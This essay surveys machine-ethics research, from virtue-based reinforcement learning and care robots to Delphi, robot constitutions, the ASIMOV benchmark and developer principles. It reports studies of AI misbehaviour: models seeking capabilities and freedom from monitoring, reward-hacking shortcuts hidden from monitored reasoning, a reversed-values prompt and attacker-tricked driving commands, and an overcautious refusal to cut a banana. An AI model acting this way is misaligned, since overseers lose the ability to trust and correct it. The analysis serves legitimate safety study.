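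They represent a virtue as a target for how often the machine should choose each kind of action. An officer might aim to act honestly 95% of the time and out of loyalty the other 5%. During training, the program maximises the following quantity:

J = expected reward − λL

L measures how far the machine's behaviour is from the target, and λ sets how much weight that distance gets. In their version, L is the mean squared difference between the actual and target frequencies.

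Suppose the officer can only refuse a bribe or take it, and taking it earns b more than refusing. Let p be the probability that the officer refuses, with a target of 0.95. L is then (p − 0.95)², and J is highest when:

p = 0.95 − b/(2λ)

When the bribe b is 1, an officer trained with λ at 1 refuses 45% of bribes, and one trained with λ at 10 refuses 90%. If the bribe doubles, the second officer refuses 85%, and if it reaches 19, that officer accepts every bribe. Raising λ increases the bribe needed to corrupt the officer completely, but for any finite λ, a large enough bribe will do so.

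In *Exploring Affinity-Based Reinforcement Learning for Designing Artificial Virtuous Agents in Stochastic Environments*, Vishwanath and Omlin (2024) tested the method on a simple game inspired by *Papers, Please*. Ghasemi and Crowley (2025) report in *Toward Virtuous Reinforcement Learning* that, across different chances of arrest, the machine chose the virtuous action more often as λ rose and approached the target when λ was large. They also point out that the game had a single agent, that the designers fixed the chance of arrest, and that the results were sensitive to the choice of λ and target.

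An officer that meets the 95% target still takes one bribe in twenty, and the target doesn't ensure that this is the bribe that would save a dying child. Vishwanath and colleagues suggest varying the target with the situation, so that a sick relative would change how the officer behaves. Someone would then have to set a target for each kind of situation, but the officer was supposed to learn much of that from experience.

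### Learning from someone admired

Selmer Bringsjord's laboratory, which wanted robots to prove that their actions were permissible, has also formalised virtue in logic. *Toward the Engineering of Virtuous Machines* (Govindarajulu, Bringsjord and Ghosh, 2018) starts from the philosopher Linda Zagzebski's view that we understand virtues by pointing to people we admire. We can recognise an honest person without a definition of honesty, just as we could use the word "water" correctly before anyone knew its chemistry.

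Their program has three steps:

1. The learner admires another agent's action if it is pleased by the action and believes that its effects have positive value overall.
2. An agent whose actions have triggered enough admiration becomes an exemplar for the learner.
3. The learner looks for a pattern in what the exemplar does and adopts it as a trait. If the exemplar is honest when talking to Jack and to Jill, the learner concludes that one should be honest when talking to anyone.

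In the demonstration, a seller in a marketplace truthfully describes one new item and one old item. An observer that regards the seller as an exemplar learns a form of honesty. When somebody asks the observer about a different item, it answers truthfully after 3.6 seconds of computation.

The program can learn from a couple of examples, and people can read what it learned, so it is a good answer to the complaint that learned virtue is opaque. However, the trait it learned was to state a fact when it believes both that the fact is true and that stating it has positive value. That trait gives it no reason to admit that an item is old if the admission would do more harm than good by its own scale of values. Govindarajulu and colleagues leave the source of that scale for future work.

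### A care robot with adjustable character

A simulated robot that reminds a resident to take her medicine is the system closest to this debate's usual example. In *Virtue Ethics For Ethically Tunable Robotic Assistants*, Ramanayake and Nallur (2024) consider what the robot should do when she says she will take it and then doesn't. It can remind her again, record the missed dose in a log that a care worker reads several times a week, or alert the care worker at once. A programmed rule requires the robot to alert the care worker.

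The robot may break the rule if an expert would approve and if doing so fits the robot's character. The expert, a practitioner with more than ten years' experience in elder care, judged a set of stored cases and stated the value behind each judgement. The robot finds the three cases most like the present one and gives the closest the most weight. Its character consists of three settings, each on a scale up to 10 in the formulas: concern for the resident's autonomy (A), concern for her wellbeing (W) and willingness to take risks (R).

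Suppose the expert cases favour recording the missed dose, out of respect for the resident's autonomy. The robot may then do so if all of these are true:

- the action's autonomy score is at least (10 − A)/10
- its wellbeing score is at least (W − 10)/10
- its risk is no more than (e^(R/4.17) − 1)/10

The designers gave recording an autonomy score of 0.5, so A must be at least 5. They calculate the wellbeing score from the importance of the medicine and the number of doses missed. For a painkiller, their formula gives about −0.5 for the first missed dose and about −0.8 for the third. If W is 4, the limit is −0.6, so the robot may record the first missed dose, provided the risk is acceptable, but not the third.

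One of the four simulated robots, with moderate settings, behaved in just this way. After the resident first missed a painkiller, it reminded her twice more and then recorded the incident. When she had already missed two doses, it kept reminding her. A robot that put her wellbeing first alerted the care worker in both cases. In the three most serious of the six test cases, which involved insulin or repeated missed doses of blood pressure medicine, all four robots sent an alert as soon as she failed to do what she had said she would.

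Two ethicists rated every robot in every case from 1 to 5, taking its character into account. Their ratings averaged 4.1, and the only rating below 3 went to the robot that kept giving reminders. But the average was 4.5 in the three cases where the expert and the rule agreed and all the robots did the same thing, and 3.7 in the three where character made a difference.

One ethicist also rated the same behaviour differently depending on the robot's values. When a resident repeatedly missed her blood pressure medicine, the ethicist gave the alert a 3 if the robot valued autonomy and a 5 if it valued wellbeing. The ethicist had expected the robot that valued autonomy to act consistently with that value and overrule the expert. That is a reasonable way to rate consistency, but the resident faces the same danger whichever robot she has.

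Ordinary people may judge robots by character too. Ramanayake and Nallur cite research by Gamez and colleagues, who found that people readily attribute virtues to artificial agents, though less strongly than to humans. This suggests residents would see a robot as patient or bossy whatever its designers intended.

The care robot's settings make its behaviour fairly easy to predict and adjust, but the robot did not learn them. The care home chooses the character, the designers choose the scores, and the robot gains experience only when people add cases to its store. This makes it closer to a rule-based robot with expert exceptions than to Aristotle's apprentice.

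### Delphi's 1.7 million judgements

All these machines learned from narrow tasks. Delphi, which the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington released in 2021, was a much larger test of whether a machine can learn moral judgement from examples alone. In *Can Machines Learn Morality?*, Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2021) describe how they trained Delphi, a language model, on 1.7 million judgements by crowdworkers about everyday situations. Users typed in an action, and Delphi returned a verdict.

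Its judgments often changed when a small change of wording mattered. It judged killing a bear to be wrong, killing a bear to save a child to be acceptable, and killing a bear to please a child to be wrong. It judged throwing a ball to be fine, throwing a metal ball to be dangerous, and throwing a meatball to be rude. A programmer would need a long time to write rules for all such cases.

Delphi's judgements matched those of crowdworkers on 92.8% of the examples that Jiang and colleagues had kept out of the training data, against 60.2% for GPT-3, the leading general language model of the day. The test examples came from the same collection as the training examples, so the result doesn't show how well Delphi would do on questions of a different kind.

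The public soon sent Delphi more than four million queries. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that Delphi had pervasive social biases and gave inconsistent answers. They explain this using the work of the philosopher John Rawls, who in 1951 suggested working out an ethical procedure from the considered judgements of many people. Rawls later added that people must sometimes reject a widely held belief because it is unjust. Delphi followed the first suggestion by drawing on many people's judgements, but nothing in its design made it discount a prejudice that enough crowdworkers shared.

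Later researchers used Delphi in other systems, for example to steer game-playing agents towards socially acceptable actions and to help detect unsafe dialogue. Others looked for moral principles it might have learned, or turned to real-life dilemmas it was not built for. Jiang and colleagues concluded that bottom-up learning also needs top-down constraints, which is roughly what Wallach and Allen had argued.

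### Is the reward a rule in disguise?

Sceptics say these machines are not examples of virtue ethics. If a designer chooses the reward and the machine learns to maximise it, the machine looks like a consequentialist. Its virtues also seem to be rules, since an islander attempts a rescue if its courage exceeds the strength of the current.

Stenseke replies that outcomes only guide the learning, and that the agent's character then produces its actions. He adds that a large network can behave in ways no simple rule describes, even if each of its units follows one. This is a fair point about large networks, but it is a weaker defence of his own islanders, because he represents each one's courage as a single number.

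Nobody told the agents how much courage to have, so in that sense they learned the details from experience. But his comparison of rewards shows that whether they learned to rescue or abandon each other depended on the reward. *Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026) accepts this point and still defends training machines in virtue. It argues that character always needs an end to serve, that people mostly assign this end for present systems, and that the same design could produce stable vices.

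Vishwanath and colleagues recognise the danger that reward-based machines will seem consequentialist, so they wanted something in addition to the reward. But as the bribery example shows, their target for honesty becomes another quantity to trade off against the reward. Ghasemi and Crowley ask whether any method of this kind can avoid reducing all its ethical guidance to one number. They suspect that the answer may depend on reinforcement learning itself rather than on particular programs.

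Ghasemi and Crowley recommend keeping a separate score for each virtue. Suppose one way of answering residents scores 0.9 for honesty and 0.5 for kindness, and another scores 0.7 and 0.8. Neither is better on both virtues, which the designers can see from separate scores but not from a total. The robot still has to answer the resident, however, and Ghasemi and Crowley concede that the scores do not determine which way it should choose.

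### Who decides whom to copy?

A robot that copies good people might not need a reward, but somebody has to identify those people. In *Adaptive Reinforcement Learning of Multi-Agent Ethically-Aligned Behaviours* (2023), Chaput, Boissier and Guillermin discuss a system that earns extra reward for behaving like an average human. They doubt that records of human behaviour really reflect ethics, since people drive too fast and act out of spite or jealousy.

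Zagzebski's theory offers the best reply, because on her view people can admire someone first and work out why later, so they need no prior definition of virtue. But a machine needs some basis for admiration, and Govindarajulu and colleagues had to give theirs a scale of values before it could admire anyone. Stenseke's islanders each meet another agent at random and copy it if it has the same goals and has been more successful at achieving them. Selfish agents therefore copied others that had been more successful at pursuing selfish goals, and the death rate rose by a third.

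Ghasemi and Crowley reply that exemplars can be imperfect, because a machine could start with rough guidance and refine it through interaction. Stenseke notes that students sometimes surpass their teachers, and that we can learn from bad people how not to behave. Both points are true of humans, but to improve on its teacher, a machine would have to tell an improvement from a mistake, which again requires a standard.

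### Honesty without an honest motive

Aristotle's virtuous person also acts for the right reasons. Sison and Redín (2021), in *A neo-aristotelian perspective on the need for artificial moral agents (AMAs)*, use Moor's example of a cash machine. It pays out the right amount, which is consistent with honesty, but it doesn't do so *from* honesty. They would call it only reliable. They think the same is true of more sophisticated machines, because a machine can at most choose the means to a goal that somebody else has set. In chess the goal is external to the player, whereas a good person's goal is partly to be good.

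Berberich and Diepold answer that they use "moral" as AI researchers use "intelligent", to describe what a machine does. They think it is enough for practical purposes if people can't distinguish the machine's moral behaviour from a human's. This is the moral Turing test that Arnold and Scheutz rejected, and it has the same weakness here. A robot that learned to be honest because honesty earned praise may stop when nobody is there to praise it, and a judge who sees only the praised behaviour would not know.

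Sison and Redín are right that none of these systems has an honest motive in Aristotle's sense, since people chose the goal in every case. It is less clear that a care home should want a robot that chooses its own goals. Such a robot would be closer to Aristotle's ideal, but its owners would have less reason to trust it with medication.

### Mistakes and unfamiliar situations

People learn courage partly by getting it wrong. On Stenseke's island, an agent that misjudges the current drowns along with the one it tried to save, which is acceptable only because the agents are simulated. Games are also a safer place to practise, and some let the player go back and choose again. The care robot avoids this risk by consulting an expert's judgements about missed doses instead of experimenting on residents. But training in simulation works only if the simulation includes what matters, and Stenseke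 warns that success in virtual settings is often hard to transfer to the real world.

A robot also needs to cope with cases unlike those in its training. The care robot can always find three nearest cases, even when none is close. Ghasemi and Crowley propose testing for this by changing a trained machine's incentives or the other agents it deals with, then checking whether its dispositions last. The immigration officer would do badly on this test because its honesty falls as soon as the bribe goes up.

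Yet designers sometimes want dispositions to change. Chaput and colleagues built learning agents that share out electricity in a simulated neighbourhood, with a reward that represents society's current ethical standards. When the reward changed, the agents adapted, and they did better than standard learning programs. Adapting is desirable if society has revised its view of fairness, but not if somebody has offered a larger bribe. Either would reach the agents as a change in reward, so people have to decide which changes the agents should learn from.

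The most direct recent evidence about trained character comes from language models. In *A Virtuous AI is an Existential Risk*, Del Pinal, Lee and Ohn (2026) wrote three sets of principles, one describing a virtuous agent in Aristotle's sense, one a subordinate agent, and one a generally helpful and harmless agent. They then trained models on answers revised to fit each set. They trained some versions only on ordinary safety questions, such as how to steal a wallet, and tested them on a different kind, such as whether they would accept being shut down without a justification. They trained other versions on both kinds.

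The virtuous models did especially well on ordinary safety. But with more training, they also showed more of the attitudes and behaviour that would be dangerous in a very powerful system, such as seeking greater capabilities and freedom from monitoring. Berberich and Diepold had predicted that a machine with the virtues of temperance and friendship to humans would have no desire for limitless self-improvement. The virtuous agent's principles included temperance, but also autonomy and a sense of self-worth, and the models seem to have learned those too. The subordinate models were the least dangerous in this respect, but the easiest for a user to turn to harmful ends.

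## Written principles applied by language models

The builders described so far either turned a moral principle into logic or numbers, or trained a machine without stating one. They could not give a machine a principle in plain language. In 2009, roboticists who were asked about programming Asimov's laws objected that the laws were in English and said, "how the heck do you program that?" *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues, 2025) quotes this remark and answers that engineers now can. A language model, a network trained on enormous amounts of text, can apply a rule written in English.

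Suppose the care home puts "Do not mislead residents" at the top of the robot's instructions. That sentence is the top-down part, because people chose it and can read and change it. The bottom-up part is the model's grasp of "mislead", learned from examples of how people use the word. Delphi had learned judgement of this kind but had no stated principles to apply. Wallach and Allen's third route had both, but its description of honesty was used only after the robot had replied, whereas a language model can take the principle into account before it replies.

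Engineers who tried to program honesty had to define false beliefs and decide how much the robot should volunteer. A language model may recognise "This is your usual evening tablet" as misleading without any of those definitions. It can also try to apply a word like "gratuitously", even though no camera or microphone can detect whether an act is gratuitous. But engineers now have to find out how the model interprets the principles. A manager could approve every sentence of the robot's written principles and still not know what the robot will do, because the model's interpretation depends on billions of weights that nobody can read.

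### Rules generated from imagined accidents

Sermanet's team at Google DeepMind calls a set of such rules a robot constitution. The team generated rules from pictures of things about to go wrong, to cover the many common-sense limits nobody would think to list, such as not putting a soft toy on a hot stove.

The team started with ordinary images of homes and offices, taken by cameras on robots and on people's heads. Gemini 1.5 Pro, a model that handles images as well as text, proposed a change that would make each scene dangerous, such as adding a small child or a chainsaw, and an image generator made the change. For each new image, Gemini described several contexts, wrote good and bad instructions for each, and drafted rules against the bad ones. One rule is "I shall never point a running chainsaw at any living being." The contexts matter because a demolition robot may have good reason to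 pick up the chainsaw, while a robot butler clearing the table does not.

A program assembled a constitution by going through the rules one at a time and adding a rule only if the constitution did not already cover it and it did not create an ethical conflict. The team then had a language model amend the rules. Given Asimov's First Law, for example, the model might generate the case of a robot that refuses to perform life-saving surgery because surgery injures the patient. It would then add a clause about minimising harm and search for another case that broke the new version. The moral adviser in GRACE made similar amendments, but only after the imagined therapist had left a patient in danger.

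Amendment makes constitutions very long. Over ten rounds, one with 128 rules grew from about 12,500 characters to almost 298,000, roughly the length of a short novel. Sermanet and colleagues admit that this is a lot for a person to read and slows the robot down. The length also weakens one of their main arguments for constitutions, that people can inspect them.

They insist that people review and edit any constitution before using it. One generated rule was "I should avoid touching door handles without adult supervision." Most owners would delete it, but a care home that wanted a staff member with the robot at all times might keep it.

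### Scores with and without a constitution

To test the constitutions, the team built the ASIMOV benchmark, a collection of situations and instructions drawn from the altered images, US hospital records of injuries, and moral dilemmas. In one case, a school custodian has just mopped the hallway and is about to leave without putting up warning signs. The model judges whether an instruction is undesirable or, if it is given a constitution, whether the instruction violates it. Its score is the percentage of its judgements that match people's.

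The team also ran the test with a prompt that told the model to treat good as bad and bad as good, while still obeying its constitution strictly. This was meant to show what would happen if somebody had corrupted the model. These are some of the results for Gemini 1.5 Pro:

| Constitution | Normal values | Reversed values | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.6% | 33.6% | 58.6% |
| Asimov's Three Laws | 85.1% | 65.1% | 75.1% |
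| Nine principles from Anthropic | 86.4% | 69.8% | 78.1% |
| "Good Person", amended once | 88.8% | 61.3% | 75.1% |
| 128 generated rules, amended ten times | 87.7% | 80.9% | 84.3% |

The headline comparison, 84.3% against 58.6%, overstates how useful constitutions are. With normal values, the long constitution added only 4.1 percentage points. The model without a constitution was also asked a vaguer question, and in the reversed test it had no rules to follow. With normal values, the model scored 86.3% even when its constitution was just "Do no harm". Three words cannot contain much guidance, so nearly all the guidance must have come from the model itself.

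We can learn more about the rules themselves from the reversed test. The "Good Person" constitution had the best normal score in the table but lost 27.5 points when the model's values were reversed, while the 128 rules lost 6.8. Sermanet and colleagues explain that a rule such as "Do not exit the fenced area" means much the same to a reader with bad values, but an appeal to goodness does not. So the constitution closest to virtue ethics worked well as long as the model already had good values.

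The differences between the best constitutions are less reliable. The team compared 339 of them, so the top scorer probably benefited from some luck. On the questions based on hospital records, a constitution of six rules raised Gemini's score from 89.7% to 94.7%, but people had labelled only 163 of those instructions, so the gain amounts to about eight answers. Amending a constitution also sometimes lowered its score. After ten rounds of amendment, the average score of Asimov's laws fell from 75.1% to 67.7%.

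In a live video demonstration, the model correctly objected to using a knife on someone's hand. It also refused to let anyone cut a banana, because of a rule about fragile items, and objected to cutting an egg, because it classified the egg as a living thing. Sermanet and colleagues regard the banana as a failure of common sense and the egg as a moral question on which people disagree. They conclude that no constitution is perfect and that a constitution always needs a capable model to interpret it.

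### From judging instructions to controlling robots

Sermanet and colleagues propose putting the constitution in a separate "safety brain" that checks each instruction before the robot's body carries it out. Arkin's governor occupies the same position, but it matches logical conditions, whereas the safety brain would use a language model to assess whether the instruction violates the constitution.

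They did not build the whole system, but they tested the check on seven driving situations in which an attacker had already tricked another model into giving a dangerous command, such as driving into a pedestrian. With some constitutions, the check caught all seven. Without a constitution, it caught five, or all seven when the prompt also asked for step-by-step reasoning and stressed that the situation was real. Having a second model check the command therefore helped at least as much as the written rules. Neither would help if the model received false information. For example, a robot told to deliver a cake would have no reason to object if it could not tell that the package contained a bomb.

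*Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (2025) introduced the team's next benchmark, ASIMOV-2.0, which added video and rules about what a particular robot's body can safely do, such as limits on force and reach. These rules can be hard to apply even though they contain no moral words. A care robot that must not lift more than five kilograms, for example, has to judge from a picture whether a resident's suitcase is too heavy. According to *ARC* (2026), every major model tested, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1, broke such limits at least 30% of the time when it had to reason about the robot's body, physics and images together. Developers have since replaced those models. The ASIMOV-2.0 team also improved results by training models to think about safety before answering.

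Newer tests measure what a model does when it can act. Google DeepMind introduced ASIMOV-Agentic in July 2026 alongside its Gemini Robotics 2 models. Forkast, a news site, reports that the test measures whether a model refuses to use its tools unsafely and asks for human help when it is uncertain. *Inspect Robots* (2026) describes a test in which current models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, control robots and receive four unsafe instructions. These are better tests of a robot's ethics than the original ASIMOV questions, because a model can recognize that an instruction is unsafe and still carry it out.

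Google relies on a language model for only part of a robot's safety. *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025) describes several layers of safety, from the model's judgement about the situation at the top to conventional collision-avoidance systems at the bottom. The models can also stop work when a person comes near, but Google DeepMind's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* warns that this feature is "not a guaranteed safety-rated system".

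### Rules and judgement in the developers' documents

AI companies also write principles for general-purpose language models. They can put the principles in the prompt, as Sermanet's team did, or use them in training, as Anthropic does in a method called Constitutional AI. Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi explain in *Hybrid Approaches for Moral Value Alignment in AI Agents* (2023) that one model compares another's answers according to a written principle, for example by choosing the answer that is "more ethical and moral". These choices train a reward model, which then trains the model that people will use. The original principles came from sources including the UN's declaration of human rights and technology companies' terms of service.

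In the constitution it published for its Claude models in January 2026, Anthropic prefers good values and judgement to strict rules. It accepts that rules are more predictable, that violations of them are easier to spot, and that it is harder for a user to argue the model out of following them. But rules fail in situations their authors did not foresee, and Anthropic worries that a model trained to follow a rule where it serves no purpose may learn to care more about protecting itself than about the person it is helping. The company therefore has only a few absolute prohibitions, such as one on helping to make weapons that could kill large numbers of people. In those cases it thinks reliability matters more than avoiding an occasional wrong answer.

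OpenAI's Model Spec puts more emphasis on who may give which instructions. Some of its rules are fixed, so neither the businesses that build on the model nor their customers can change them. Other rules are defaults that they can change, and a business's instructions normally take priority over a customer's. OpenAI expects the model to consider what people intend as well as their literal words. If the care home's robot used such a model, the home could forbid it to discuss medication, and a resident could not lift the ban just by asking. The model would still have to judge whether "Is this the one that made me dizzy?" counts as discussing medication.

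Both companies combine fixed rules with judgement, much as Wallach and Allen recommended, and both reserve the fixed rules mainly for cases where a mistake could do serious harm. Anthropic reasons much like a virtue ethicist who accepts a few absolute prohibitions. But Sermanet's reversed test suggests that relying on judgement is risky, since general principles give little protection if training has left the model with bad values.

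Neither approach settles whose principles the model should follow. The philosophers Nick Schuster and Daniel Kilov argue that constitutional AI cannot give its answers enough justification or political legitimacy on moral questions where reasonable people disagree. MINT's *Moral Disagreement and the Limits of AI Value Alignment* (2025) summarises their argument, which applies equally to crowdsourced judgements like Delphi's. A care home has an easier task than a company whose model serves the whole world, because it can at least ask its residents, their families and its staff.

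### Between imposed and inferred morality

Tennant and colleagues place methods of this kind on a spectrum, from explicit rules that people impose to human values that the machine infers. The explicit rules may be written in deontic logic or in a document like the Model Spec. Inverse reinforcement learning and reinforcement learning from human feedback are at the inferred end. In the latter, people rank a model's answers and training makes the preferred kind more likely. Constitutional AI falls in between, though nearer the inferred end, because the model learns the connection between principle and behaviour in a form that people can hardly interpret.

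The line is useful for comparing methods, but it puts two documents of the same kind far apart. A model needs learned judgement to apply "Protect people's privacy" whether it reads the words in a prompt or encounters them in training. Tennant and colleagues partly recognise this when they observe that the Model Spec approach assumes a general ability to reason. It would be clearer to ask separately who states the principle and who interprets it. In Arkin's governor, people do nearly all of both. In a constitutional model, people state the principle and the model interprets it. In Sermanet's system, a model also drafts the principle.

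Tennant and colleagues argue for a middle position, in which people state the moral aim and the machine learns how to achieve it. They largely share Wallach and Allen's reasons, but add that regulators can easily oversee explicit rules, and that an attacker could plant bad examples for a machine to learn from.

One of their examples uses the prisoner's dilemma. Each player gets 3 points if both cooperate and 2 if both cheat. If only one cheats, the cheat gets 4 and the other player 1. Instead of its own points, the learning agent receives a moral reward, which the designers write as a formula. With M for the agent's points and N for its opponent's, a utilitarian agent receives M + N. An agent with the virtue of equality receives:

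1 − |M − N| / (M + N)

| What the players do | Points | Utilitarian reward | Equality reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 3 and 3 | 6 | 1 |
| One cheats | 4 and 1 | 5 | 0.4 |
| Both cheat | 2 and 2 | 4 | 1 |

The agent that values equality has no reason to prefer cooperation to mutual cheating, since both give the players equal payoffs. Tennant and colleagues also describe a mixed version that adds a reward for kindness when the agent cooperates, which makes mutual cooperation the best outcome. A language model told in English to "play fairly" might never have treated the two outcomes as equally good. But anyone can find the formula's flaw with a short calculation, while finding out how a language model understands "fairly" requires testing it in many situations.

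*Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles* (2019) makes a more basic objection, that the hybrid approach of Allen and his colleagues may be a useful way to teach a machine but "does not add up to genuine ethical reasoning". A care home that wanted only good behaviour could still use the approach, but Scheutz and Arnold could not accept it, because they want the robot to act for reasons it can give to the people it works with.

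### Are the model's stated reasons its real ones?

Language models give reasons fluently. In one of Sermanet's examples, a robot chef is told to leave the kitchen with the stove on. Gemini answers that this violates the constitution, explains that an unattended stove is a fire hazard, suggests turning it off first and cites the relevant rule. Staff would probably find this more helpful than the short label that Arkin's governor displays. But the printed answer gives the verdict before the explanation. Since language models write their answers from beginning to end, the written explanation cannot have produced the verdict, though the same hidden computation may have produced both.

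Many models now write out their reasoning before they answer, which looks more like the accountable process that Scheutz and Arnold wanted. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), shows how training can undermine that process. The quoted passage describes a small training run that did not contribute to any released model. The model could sometimes earn its reward by taking a shortcut instead of doing the task properly. The training process could also see the model's written reasoning, and so put direct pressure on it.

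During training, words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, while signs of shortcuts in its actual solutions became 26% more frequent. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the total number of shortcuts rose in line with the signs, the number of unmentioned shortcuts roughly quadrupled. In a comparable run where the training process could not see the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the pressure on the reasoning made the model mention them less.

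Suppose the care robot's reasoning includes the line "She will refuse the tablet if I tell her the truth", and the home trains it not to write such things. The robot may stop writing them but keep misleading her. The staff would then lose their best warning, and the records would look better.

This was one small run, and it concerned shortcuts rather than moral choices. Even at the end, the model mentioned almost two thirds of its shortcuts, so its reasoning was still worth reading, and the run does not show that a model's stated reasons are usually false. It shows that a record with nothing suspicious in it is weak evidence of good behaviour, especially if training has rewarded clean records. It also supports Arnold and Scheutz's objection to the moral Turing test, since a machine can learn to give better answers about its conduct without behaving any better.

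Systems that reason in logic do not have this problem. Bringsjord's robots may act only if the software finds a proof that the action is permissible, so the proof is part of what causes the action. Deleting the printed copy of the proof would not change the robot's behavior. Similarly, when Arkin's governor reports that it blocked an attack because of a cemetery, the cemetery constraint did block it. But any learned part of the system can reintroduce the problem. If a neural network supplies the statement "the resident is in severe pain", the proof shows what follows from the statement but not why the network produced it.

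Engineers can also use logic to check behaviour without relying on a model's account of itself. *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026) describes SAFE-SMART, a test for vehicles and other machines that navigate on their own. The test translates safety requirements from ordinary language into temporal logic, which Scheutz's group also uses, and checks the machine's recorded movements against them. If the translation is right, this can reveal that a machine broke a rule even if its reasoning never mentioned doing so, but it cannot reveal why the machine broke it.

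Engineers can learn more about the reasons for a robot's behaviour by changing a rule and seeing whether the behaviour changes. Sermanet's reversed test was similar, but it changed the model's values and kept the constitution the same. In the painkiller case, engineers could run the same request many times in simulation, with and without the rule about the physician's consent. If the robot refused to open the cabinet just as often without the rule, the rule it had been citing was probably not the reason.
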